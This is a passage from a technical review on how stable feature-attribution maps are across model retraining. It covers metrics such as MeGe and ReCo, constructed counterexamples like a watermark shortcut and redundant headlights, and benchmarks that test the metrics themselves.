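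### Accurate models of different kinds

A practitioner may also replace a model with one of another kind. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana B (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 tabular datasets. The study compares SHAP scores only for the test inputs on which all five models predict the same class, about 68 per cent of the total. The rank correlation of the scores averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

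In data on reoffending, one of the tree-based models and the logistic regression rated some of the same defendants as high-risk. For these defendants, the tree-based model put most weight on prior convictions, while the logistic regression put most weight on age.

A smaller comparison adds neural networks and gives these average correlations:

| | Linear | Tree-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.827 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
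| Tree-based | 0.525 | 0.717 | 0.509 |
| Neural | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.552 |

The comparison between two neural networks is the most relevant to retraining stability. Their explanations agreed barely more than those of a neural network and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to the randomness of training and accepts that it complicates the paper's main claim that the kind of model determines the explanation.

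Part of the gap between trees and linear models must come from the models themselves. In a linear model with weights $w_j$, the SHAP score of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, so it never depends on the other features. A tree-based model can learn that experience raises income more for people with a degree, and its score for experience then depends on education. Agreement on the class is also a loose condition, because probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same class even though SHAP divides very different totals among the features.

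But the attribution method may add to the gap. The study uses an exact version of SHAP for the trees and a sampling version for the logistic regression. Sampling noise was small, with a variance of 0.007 between runs compared with 0.145 between models, but the two versions could still differ systematically. When the study applied another method, LIME, to every model on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana B attributes this to LIME fitting a linear approximation to each model, which makes the models look more alike. A difference between the two SHAP versions may also have contributed.

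The paper's central control can't show that training randomness is unimportant. The paper trains XGBoost, a tree-based model, with different seeds on identical data and finds a rank correlation of exactly 1.000. But XGBoost's default settings sample neither rows nor features, so the seed probably changed nothing and the study compared each model with a copy of itself.

### Earlier studies and what newer work confirms

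Watson, Hasan and Al Moubayed reported in 2022 that networks with identical architectures can produce different explanations. According to Apicella and colleagues, the 2022 study found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients explanations varied significantly with training settings, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. Watson and colleagues also measured the quality of the explanations, to separate differences between models from artefacts of the attribution method. The newer experiments confirm that the starting weights and the order of the examples both affect the maps, and show that the starting weights matter more, at least on tabular data.

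*An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller et al., 2023) compares explanations across datasets, models and attribution methods, and concludes that the choice of metric and hyperparameter tuning both matter. Hwang and colleagues' results support the point about metrics. When they measured Euclidean distance, almost none of the reruns exceeded their threshold for random variation, even on the dataset where the top three features changed in 49 per cent of cases.

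Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, studied the effect of dataset size. They used five tabular datasets with 100 to 18,876 rows. On each, they tried 17 kinds of model and kept the best three, plus an ensemble of those three. They then trained on subsets of 16 rows, 32 rows and so on, with ten folds at each size, and computed SHAP scores on a separate test set.

This procedure is similar to the cross-training used for MeGe. Any two of the ten models share eight ninths of their training rows regardless of subset size, so a rise in agreement cannot come from a larger overlap in the data.

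They compared both the top features and a weighted cosine similarity. The weights multiply each feature's score by its average importance, so that unimportant features, whose order may be random, count for little:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|\,\|w_2\|}, \qquad w_{i,k} = |\phi_{i,k}| \cdot \overline{|\phi_k|}$$

Poiret and colleagues found that explanations varied greatly with fewer than 128 rows and gradually converged with more, both between folds and between kinds of model. The ensemble's explanations often agreed better than those of the single models. The study didn't separate the variation caused by SHAP's sampling from that caused by training, and it left neural networks to later work.

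This result fits Hwang and colleagues' finding that training causes more of the variation on small datasets. Their finding also limits how far the result applies, because a larger dataset does not remove the noise from a fixed number of background rows. The evidence for image networks is mixed, since halving the training data sometimes raised MeGe.

### Correlation with the average explanation

With 100 retrained networks, comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, use a cheaper measure for text classifiers, the correlation of each explanation with the average one. It replaces a signal-to-noise ratio from earlier work. If $a_{s,w}$ is the relevance that network $s$ gives to word $w$, the earlier quantities are

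$$\text{Signal} = \operatorname{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}_s[a_{s,w}]\big) \qquad \text{Noise} = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\operatorname{Var}_s(a_{s,w})\big] \qquad \text{SNR} = \frac{\text{Signal}}{\text{Noise}}$$

The signal is large when the average explanation separates important words from unimportant ones, and the noise is large when the networks give the same word different scores.

Bogaert and colleagues show that the ratio can miss a change in the order of the words. Take a text of four words and two networks, A and B, in two different cases:

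| Word | Case 1, A | Case 1, B | Case 2, A | Case 2, B | Average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In both cases the signal is 1.25, the noise is 1 and the ratio is 1.25. But in case 1 the networks rank the words identically, and each network's correlation with the average is 1. In case 2 they disagree about which word matters most, and their correlations with the average are 0.87 and 0.60.

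The correlation has the opposite weakness. In case 1, network A scores every word two points higher than network B, but this difference does not affect the correlation. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend using the correlation to compare many settings, and box plots to examine individual words more closely.

If the noise is independent from word to word, the correlation between two networks' explanations is roughly SNR/(1 + SNR), where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. The correlation between one network's explanation and the average over many networks is roughly the square root of that. At an SNR of 1, these correlations are 0.5 and 0.71. Because the correlation with the average is higher, it is not directly comparable with the pairwise rank correlations in other studies.

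To keep an explanation from contributing to the average it is compared with, Bogaert and colleagues compute the average from 90 networks and correlate it with the other ten, then rotate. They apply the transformation $F = \operatorname{arctanh}(\rho)$, which makes the correlations approximately normal, and obtain an interval for the average from $m$ networks:

$$\left[\tanh\left(\bar{F} - \frac{2\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}\right),\; \tanh\left(\bar{F} + \frac{2\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}\right)\right]$$

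For example, if the transformed values for 100 networks have an average of 0.867 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the average correlation is 0.70, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.73.

They tested the measure on 10,000 French newspaper texts, using the language model CamemBERT to classify each as information or opinion. They trained 200 networks with different seeds and kept the 100 most accurate, after checking that the best and worst of these did not differ significantly. They then applied LRP to texts for which all 100 networks predicted the same class.

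In one version they retrained the whole network, and in another only its final classification part. The explanations were much more stable in the second version. When each explanation was limited to its seven most relevant words, the explanations from all 100 partly retrained networks together included only ten different words of a 51-word text, while those from the fully retrained networks included most of the text. LRP was the same in both versions, so the extra variation in the first came from what retraining had changed in the network.

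An average can also misrepresent the networks it is taken over. If half of them rely on one word and half on another, the average highlights both words, even though no single network relies on both. Bogaert and colleagues raise the possibility that networks cluster in this way but leave open whether their own do.

### What seeds and folds can each measure

Experiments that change only the random seed measure how much maps vary when the training data stay the same. Fold-based scores such as MeGe cannot isolate this variation. If changing the seed alone makes the maps differ as much as changing the fold does, MeGe mainly measures the randomness of training rather than how many examples support the evidence in a map.

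Fold-based scores measure the effect of changing the training data, which Apicella and colleagues and Bogaert and colleagues hold fixed. Only a fold design compares a network that trained on a given photograph with one that did not. ReCo also uses pairs whose predictions differ, whereas Apicella and colleagues, Thackshanaramana B, and Bogaert and colleagues exclude them. When every network must agree, the inputs that remain are the easier ones, and their explanations may be unusually stable.

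The two designs could be combined. Training five networks with different seeds for each of five folds would give 25 networks, with 50 pairs that differ only in the seed and 250 that differ in both the seed and the data. The difference between the two groups' distances would estimate how much the change of data adds. Rerunning RISE or SHAP a few times on each network would also show how much of the distance comes from sampling.

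## Constructed cases where stability and quality come apart

Nobody knows for certain which pixels a real network uses, so it is hard to tell what caused a high or low stability score. In the four constructed examples below, we know what the networks use. In each example, a stability score would mislead anyone who used it to measure the quality of the maps.

### A map that ignores the network

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. If someone presents its output as an attribution map, MeGe is 1 because retraining never changes the map. The same is true of the method that scores pixels by their closeness to the centre.

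ReCo does not give this case a high score, because every distance is 0 in both the agreement set and the disagreement set, so no threshold can separate them. With ordinary rates, ReCo is 0, which Fel and colleagues define as complete inconsistency. The formula as printed gives no value.

A high MeGe therefore doesn't show that a map depends on the network. Fel and colleagues used random maps as their control, and the *User guidelines* for Quantus, a software library for evaluating attribution maps, also recommend a random control. This control is too easy to beat on a stability score because random maps change every time. An edge detector would be harder to beat.

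### The weight-randomization test

Some real attribution methods come close to this extreme. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, noticed that several methods produced maps that looked much like the output of an edge detector. To find out which methods ignore the network, they progressively replaced its trained weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomized single layers while leaving the others intact.

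Randomizing the network's layers changed the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also barely changed.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's shape. As more layers were randomized, the maps' rank correlation with the originals stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept them. For example, the scores 4, 3, 2, 1 and 4, −3, −2, 1 have a rank correlation of 1 without their signs and 0.2 with them. The distance used for MeGe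 takes the absolute value of the correlation but keeps the signs of the scores, so these two maps are 0.8 apart.

Grad-CAM's success also depends on the measure. Its maps for an ImageNet network stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed, when compared by SSIM, which measures similarity in local patterns. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies the test to a newer image classifier, also reports more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation.

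Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance to edge detectors with a very small network. It slides one 3 × 3 filter with weights $w_{kl}$ over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's result is zero or more, and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly bright area the filter gives the same result everywhere, so the nine values of $a$ are all 1 or all 0. Every pixel there has the same gradient, either the sum of the nine weights or 0. The gradient can only vary near an edge, and this is true of random weights as well as trained ones.

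In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. This test complements MeGe well. A useful method should give a small distance between the maps of two good networks and a large distance between those of a good network and one trained on shuffled labels. An edge detector gives a distance of 0 in both comparisons.

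*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the weight test's result depends on the images. Its modified checks use pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network, so it passed, as did the plain gradient. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, concludes that failing the test does not prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general. For some combinations of method and task, the architecture alone may be enough to produce plausible maps.

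Some evidence still counts against guided backpropagation. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified during the backward pass responded to randomization. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input. Its maps can therefore be right about a network and still contain much that comes from the image alone. The edge detector is a valid counterexample to MeGe regardless, because it never uses the network.

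In Xplique, the software library that includes MeGe, DEEL also offers a weight-randomization metric, so users can easily run both.

### A watermark in every fold

Suppose that a dataset has 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of them of horses, and that 900 of the horse pictures have the same photographer's watermark in one corner. A random split into five folds puts about 180 of these in each fold, so every network trains on about 720 watermarked horses. All five networks learn to recognise the watermark. These are the maps from two of them for one picture:

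| Part of the picture | Score, network 1 | Score, network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner with watermark | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Head | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Legs | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Background | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The order is the same, so the distance is 0. If this holds for every picture that both networks get right, MeGe is 1. If each score also equals the drop in the logit from blacking out that part, μ-fidelity is 1 too.

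ReCo can be just as high. On a few pictures the watermark is faint, and one network fails to detect it and misclassifies them. If that network's map ranks the corner last and leaves the other parts in the same order, its rank correlation with the other network's map is −0.2 and the distance is 0.8. ReCo is then 1, because all agreement distances are 0 and all disagreement distances are 0.8.

So a method can have perfect scores on all three measures while the networks have learned next to nothing about horses. The Quantus guidelines call this kind of failure a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Test accuracy would not reveal the failure either, because new photographs from the same source also have the watermark.

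Still, the maps are correct and useful, because the bright corner is an obvious warning to anyone who looks at them. MeGe also correctly indicates that many training examples support this evidence, but it would be wrong to conclude that the evidence has anything to do with horses.

Splitting the data differently, with all 900 watermarked pictures in one fold of 2,000, would expose the watermark. The network trained without that fold never sees the watermark and has to learn to recognize horses from the other 100 horse pictures. For each watermarked picture, all four comparisons include this network. If its maps are 0.8 away from the others, MeGe for the pictures it classifies correctly is 1/1.8, or 0.56. However, this split requires knowing where the pictures came from, and the network trained on few horses may be less accurate than the rest.

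### Two redundant features

The Quantus guidelines describe a model that uses only one of two highly correlated features. After retraining, it may use the other. The attribution map then changes, and a user may think the attribution method is unstable, although each map correctly showed which feature its network used.

For a version with numbers, take pictures of cars divided into eight patches. Patch 1 is the left headlight and patch 2 the right one, and they are always equally bright. Two linear networks, A and B, have these weights:

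| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Network B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both networks give the headlights a total weight of 0.9, so their outputs are the same for every picture. Their Saliency maps are their weights. Patches 1 and 2 each differ by seven ranks between the two maps, so the squared differences add up to 98. This gives a rank correlation of −0.17 and a distance of 0.83.

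If three of the five networks from cross-training are like A and two are like B, 60 per cent of the comparisons are between an A-like network and a B-like one. The average distance is 0.5 and MeGe is 0.67, far below the edge detector's 1, even though these maps are exactly right. ReCo is undefined because the networks never disagree, which leaves the disagreement set empty.

A low MeGe therefore does not prove that an attribution method is bad. But the score of 0.67 correctly reflects that the two networks use different evidence. If a car's left headlight is broken and dark, network A's output drops by 0.8 and network B's by only 0.1. Someone choosing between the networks would want to know about this difference, which their identical accuracy on the dataset does not reveal.

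If we know which features are redundant, we can add their scores before comparing the maps. Both networks then give the pair of headlights 0.9, all the other scores match, and the distance is 0. In photographs, it is much harder to tell which groups of pixels carry the same information.

### One region, two readings

An attribution map shows which parts of the input a network used to make its prediction. Two networks can use the same parts and still make different predictions, but ReCo assumes that networks with different predictions should have different maps.

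Take a photograph of a speed-limit sign with the number 80. Network A predicts "80" and network B predicts "30". Both are linear and use only the first digit, which we divide into four equally bright parts:

| Part of the digit | Weight for "80", both networks | Weight for "30", both networks |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Bottom left | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Top right | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0.1 | 0.2 |

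When every part has a brightness of 1, the weights add up to 1.0 for either number. The networks differ only in a constant of 0.1, which network A adds to the logit for "80" and network B adds to the logit for "30".

If both Saliency maps explain the correct class, "80", they are identical. Each map is correct, but the pair violates ReCo's condition. The maps are also identical on pictures that both networks classify correctly, so every distance is 0 and ReCo is 0.

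If each map instead explains its own network's prediction, ReCo rises to 1, although the networks have not changed. When the networks disagree, network A's map has the weights for "80" and network B's has the weights for "30", so the distance between the maps is 0.8. When the networks agree, the distance is still 0 because both maps explain the same class.

In the 2022 paper, Fel and colleagues refer only to "the class of interest", whereas the preprint uses each network's predicted class. To compare ReCo scores from two implementations, readers need to know which class each one uses.

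The example shows that the condition is not a rule of logic. A map is only part of an explanation, and here it leaves out the constants, so two contradictory predictions can have the same map without inconsistency.

A few pairs like this one do not make ReCo useless, because it compares thousands of distances and they would hardly affect it. If networks that disagree usually rely on different parts of the image, a high ReCo reflects a real difference between the networks. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and the answer probably depends on the dataset. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, so networks that disagree about one will often rely on the same part of the image. Networks that disagree about a street scene may well rely on different objects.

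### Is the explanation about the network or about the data?

Whether the headlight maps are good depends on what they are supposed to explain. On one view, a map should explain a single network, so the map for network A should give the left headlight 0.8 regardless of other networks. On the other view, a map should show a pattern in the data, and a map that changes with every retraining reflects chance in training instead.

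Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that much of the disagreement over what makes a good explanation comes from not saying whether the aim is to learn about real patterns in the world or to account for how a model reached its output. Hancox-Li defines an explanation as robust if several methods, each at least partly independent of the others, produce it. Robustness matters to the extent that we want to learn about real patterns in the world, but it may not matter at all to someone who only needs to account for the model's output.

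The case for robustness comes from the philosophy of science, where writers since the biologist Richard Levins have treated agreement between independent methods as a sign that a result is real. If a single method has a 30 per cent chance of error, its result is fairly doubtful. The chance that five independent methods with that error rate are all wrong is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2 per cent, so a result they agree on is much less doubtful.

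Agreement between networks is weaker evidence when the networks are not independent. Networks from cross-training share an architecture, a training procedure and most of their data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the dataset has a misleading watermark, all five networks may learn it, and their agreement then adds almost no evidence. Hancox-Li leaves open in what sense equally good models are independent. He also discusses philosophers' objection that agreement between theoretical models is not empirical evidence. He replies that machine learning models are built on data, but this reply is weak when all the models are built on the same data.

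As an example of unstable explanations, Hancox-Li cites work by Dong and Rudin on the data behind COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among models with almost equal accuracy, those that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history. Presenting one of these models as "the explanation" would misrepresent the data, since race may look unimportant only because of which model was chosen. Hancox-Li warns that explanations like this can be a moral hazard. A vendor who wanted to play down the role of race could choose a model that gives it little importance.

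A defendant who wants to know why a program rated him a high risk is asking a different question, about the one model that produced the rating. If that model relied on race, the explanation has to show that, even if every retrained version would have relied on criminal history.

The headlight example shows that no single map can accurately describe both the data and a particular network. A method that split the credit equally would give each headlight 0.45 in both networks, so the distance between the maps would be 0 and MeGe would be 1. This map describes the data well, because the two headlights carry the same information. But its μ-fidelity for network A is only 0.65, compared with 1 for the exact map, and it would greatly overstate how much A depends on the right headlight. For auditing network A, the exact map is better despite its lower MeGe.

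### What a fidelity check would catch

Fel and colleagues proposed MeGe and ReCo as criteria for choosing an explanation method in addition to fidelity, which they describe as a first step towards a good explanation. On ImageNet, they compared methods on fidelity first, and RISE and Grad-CAM scored highest. Of those two, RISE scored better on MeGe and ReCo.

With a fidelity check included, the four examples have these scores, using ordinary rates for ReCo:

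| Example | μ-fidelity | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | depends on the network | 1 | 0 |
| Watermark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Headlights | 1 | 0.67 | undefined |
| Speed-limit sign | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

Only the edge detector is likely to fail the μ-fidelity check, and even it may pass. Suppose it gives four equally bright patches the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. Its μ-fidelity is 1 for a linear network with the weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and −1 for a network with the same weights in reverse order. An edge detector passes if the network relies on edges, as many image classifiers partly do, so the weight-randomization test is more reliable here.

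The other three examples pass because their maps are correct. Fel and colleagues call fidelity a "confidence bound" on the other two scores, though it is not a bound in the mathematical sense. The idea works for the headlights, where a μ-fidelity of 1 rules out the attribution method as the cause of the low MeGe, so the networks themselves must differ. For the watermark, the same reasoning correctly implies that all five networks use the same evidence, but judging whether that evidence is relevant to horses requires either pictures from another source or knowledge of horses. Fidelity does not help with the speed-limit sign, because ReCo can be 0 or 1 with the same two networks and perfectly accurate maps.

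## Benchmarks that test the metrics themselves

Metrics for attribution maps can be wrong, so some researchers test the metrics themselves. They apply a metric to maps whose correct score they know, or they disturb the images and networks and check how the score changes. The experiments below cover input stability, rerun stability and fidelity. None of them includes MeGe or ReCo, and none tests whether stable maps help people understand a network. Several results still matter for retraining, because any stability score needs a way to measure the distance between maps, and fidelity is the usual standard for judging such scores.

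### Exact maps and random maps

In *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested two metrics, average sensitivity and max-sensitivity. These are the mean and the largest change in a map under small perturbations of the image, so a low value means a stable map.

For one test, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. They trained it on 50,000 artificial pictures of squares, crosses and circles to predict a number calculated from the shapes. The path a picture takes through the tree shows which pixels the tree used. Each of these pixels gets a score for how much its question improved the sorting of the training examples, and all other pixels get zero. Both metrics gave 0.000, the value the researchers expected for exact maps.

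In the other test, they replaced the maps with Gaussian noise and the predictions with random numbers between 0 and 1. They expected both metrics to be 1.0, meaning no stability, but max-sensitivity was 0.011 and average sensitivity was 0.010. They conclude that both metrics are unreliable because random maps score as almost perfectly stable.

This conclusion depends on the expected value of 1.0, which does not follow from the definition. Two independent maps of $K$ pixels, each filled with Gaussian noise of variance 1, are a Euclidean distance of about $\sqrt{2K}$ apart, or 141 for 10,000 pixels. The reported values are thousands of times lower, so the software probably rescaled the maps or divided the change by the size of the image. Independent random maps are equally far apart however close the inputs are, so the low values are not explained by the restriction to nearby inputs, which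 Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame.

The metrics gave the random maps higher values than the exact ones, but readers can't tell whether 0.011 is high or low without knowing what unrelated maps would score under the same settings. This is less of a problem for MeGe in theory, because unrelated maps should score about 0.5. But some published MeGe scores are lower than that, so it would be useful to report the score of random maps next to them.

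The decision-tree test is harder to transfer. An exact map can be unstable even under small changes in the input. If a tree splits on whether a pixel is brighter than 0.5, a change from 0.499 to 0.501 sends the picture down another branch, where the tree may use different pixels. The result of 0.000 shows only that the perturbations in this experiment hardly ever had such an effect. Retraining is much more likely to change the maps, because a small change in the data often gives a decision tree different splits. The exact maps of two retrained trees could then have little in common, so there is no known correct value to compare MeGe against.

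### Resilience to noise and reaction to disruption

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a framework that tests metrics without needing a correct value. It checks whether a metric gives consistent results, on the principle that a good metric should hardly respond to a trivial change but respond clearly to a severe one.

A change counts as minor if the predicted class stays the same and as disruptive if it does not. MetaQuantus makes both kinds of change to the images and, separately, to the network. For images it adds random noise, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor change and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. For the network it multiplies every weight by a random number that averages 1, with a small or a large spread. It then computes four quantities, all between 0 and 1:

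- After minor changes, the average p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the metric's scores before and after the change. A high p-value means that the scores look alike.
- After disruptive changes, one minus the average p-value of the same test.
- After minor changes, how often an attribution method keeps its rank for an image.
- After disruptive changes, how often a map gets a worse score than before.

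The overall score is the average of the four. This table gives results on ImageNet for two input-stability metrics and μ-fidelity, averaged over the tests with images and with weights. The last column is for a dummy metric that Hedström and colleagues built to check the framework. It always returns the same numbers.

| Quantity | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz constant | μ-fidelity | Dummy metric |
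|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar scores after minor changes | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Different scores after disruption | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Same ranks after minor changes | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Worse scores after disruption | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.480 | 0.500 |

Hedström and colleagues report that, across four datasets, stability metrics and randomization tests scored highest overall among the five kinds of metric. On ImageNet, stability metrics lead only slightly, averaging 0.61, compared with 0.60 for metrics of how simple a map is and 0.59 for fidelity metrics. The individual scores have standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.10. The dummy metric is also not far behind, at 0.50.

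Because the benchmark uses p-values, the best possible overall score for a metric that involves random sampling is about 0.875, not 1. If a minor change affects such a metric only through random variation, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Values near 0.5 in the first row are therefore as good as one can expect.

Max-sensitivity got its lowest value in one of the two kinds of test. Disruption changed its scores so clearly that the second quantity was 1.000, but only 2.3 per cent of the maps got a worse score. Most maps therefore scored as more stable after the disruption. This may be an accurate measurement, although MetaQuantus treats it as a failure. The definition of input stability does not require a ruined network to have unstable maps. If all of a network's weights were zero, for example, its gradient would be zero for every image, and its Saliency maps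 would be perfectly stable.

Fel and colleagues made a similar assumption when they damaged networks and expected MeGe and ReCo to fall. Their test corresponds to the disruption half of MetaQuantus. A test for the resilience half would repeat cross-training with new random folds and seeds and check whether the attribution methods keep their order. This would take a lot of compute, because each repetition requires training five networks, but it would show which differences between methods are larger than chance.

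A perfect result would not establish that a metric measures the right thing. Hedström and colleagues distinguish reliability from validity, and their framework tests only reliability because testing validity would require correct maps. MeGe, for example, would give an edge detector a score of 1 in every repetition, but that consistency would not show that the edge detector explains the network.

### How reliable are fidelity metrics?

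Stability scores are often compared with fidelity scores, so errors in the fidelity scores can make a stability score look better or worse than it is. In the MetaQuantus results, μ-fidelity ranks attribution methods the least consistently of the three metrics in the table. After a minor change, a method kept its rank in only 34 per cent of cases, and ranking the three methods at random would give 33 per cent.

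This result applies to individual images, and averages are more reliable. If random error shifts μ-fidelity by 0.2 on a typical image, it shifts an average over 10,000 images by about 0.002. Fel and colleagues averaged over that many, so the noise is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's large lead in their tables. Averaging does not remove an error that shifts every image's score in the same direction, such as one caused by a baseline colour that favours one method.

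Hedström and colleagues say the rankings are inconsistent because fidelity metrics are sensitive to their settings, and they cite earlier evidence that includes Tomsett and colleagues' *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020). When Hedström's team tested 12 settings for μ-fidelity, the overall MetaQuantus score varied little. The settings were therefore about equally reliable, but they may still have ranked the attribution methods differently.

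Fidelity metrics can also contradict each other. In an example with handwritten digits, Hedström and colleagues compared plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM using μ-fidelity and pixel flipping, which erases pixels in order of their scores and records how the output changes. The plain gradient ranked first on one metric and last on the other.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found the same problem in a much larger study. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. The images come from ImageNet and from sets of retina scans and satellite pictures. For these, the benchmark uses two convolutional networks and one Transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a series of patches.

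The metrics disagree partly because some of them resemble particular attribution methods. Occlusion computes a map by covering regions of the image, and region perturbation, a fidelity metric, also covers regions. Occlusion ranked 3rd out of 17 methods on region perturbation but 16th on pixel flipping, which works at a finer scale. Klein and colleagues also found that metrics designed to correct known faults in others could correlate negatively with the metrics they were meant to improve on. For example, pixel flipping can create unnatural images on which the network's output is close to random. ROAD partly avoids this problem by replacing the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, and it ranks the methods quite differently.

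This weakens any claim that a stability score is good because it agrees with "fidelity", or bad because it disagrees. Fel and Vigouroux found that ReCo and μ-fidelity ranked the five methods in the same order on CIFAR-10, but another fidelity metric might have ranked them differently.

### Do stable methods also have high fidelity?

Klein and colleagues reduce the influence of any one metric by averaging the ranks from 11 fidelity metrics and, separately, from six input-stability metrics. Attention methods, which use a Transformer's internal weighting of image patches, apply only to Transformers, so there are 14 methods for convolutional networks and 17 for Transformers. These are the positions for images, where 1 is best:

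| Method and network | Fidelity | Input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, convolutional | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Integrated Gradients, convolutional | 6 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Grad-CAM, Transformer | 9.5 of 17 | 12.5 of 17 |
| Integrated Gradients, Transformer | 6.5 of 17 | 5 of 17 |

Grad-CAM scores well on both criteria for convolutional networks but below average on both for Transformers, where Integrated Gradients does better. Klein and colleagues suggest that the last layers of different networks may represent images differently, which would affect methods that use only those layers. Fel and colleagues recommended Grad-CAM based on results from convolutional networks, so there is little reason to assume that their recommendation holds for Transformers.

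Across all methods, the published rankings give a rank correlation between fidelity and input stability of 0.65 for convolutional networks and 0.70 for the Transformer. Much of the agreement for convolutional networks comes from LIME and a version of SHAP, which both fit a simple model to the network and ranked last on both criteria. Without them, the correlation for convolutional networks falls to 0.44. A user choosing among the better methods would therefore learn less about fidelity from stability than the overall correlation suggests.

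Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the clearest exception. On convolutional networks, it tied for first on stability with Grad-CAM and Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses baselines drawn from the data. But LRP tied for 11th on fidelity, while Expected Gradients came first, so a stable method can have high or low fidelity.

The average ranks also hide disagreement among the stability metrics. The next table gives the positions out of 17 with all three image networks combined. Continuity compares maps as the image shifts sideways. The three relative measures divide the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input, the output or the network's internal values.

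| Stability metric | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz constant | 8 | 1 |
| Max-sensitivity | 12 | 1 |
| Continuity | 1 | 13 |
| Relative input stability | 6 | 11 |
| Relative output stability | 6 | 12 |
| Relative representation stability | 6 | 12 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first on the two metrics that use the absolute change in the map and near the bottom on those that use the relative change. One likely reason is that its maps contain a few strong pixels and many weak ones, so the typical difference between two maps is small in absolute terms but large compared with the map itself. Grad-CAM ranks first on continuity, which fits its coarse maps.

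The choice of distance or similarity measure also affects retraining stability scores. A score based on Euclidean distance could order the attribution methods differently from MeGe and ReCo, which use rank correlation, even if the networks were the same.

A method's input stability may also be a poor predictor of its retraining stability. Fel and Vigouroux's CIFAR-10 table reports both for five methods. Average sensitivity, with low values counted as good, has a rank correlation of 0.5 with MeGe and 0.9 with ReCo, though five methods are too few for either figure to be precise. SmoothGrad's much lower average sensitivity came with almost no gain in MeGe. Klein and colleagues, who rescale each map before comparing, found no substantial gain from SmoothGrad even in input stability.

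Klein and colleagues also warn against substituting metrics for human judgement. Grad-CAM maps scored as more complex than most pixel-by-pixel maps on their simplicity metrics, although the researchers found the Grad-CAM maps less noisy and better localized. They recommend either new metrics or careful user studies. Rankings of this kind likewise cannot show whether people make better decisions with stable maps.

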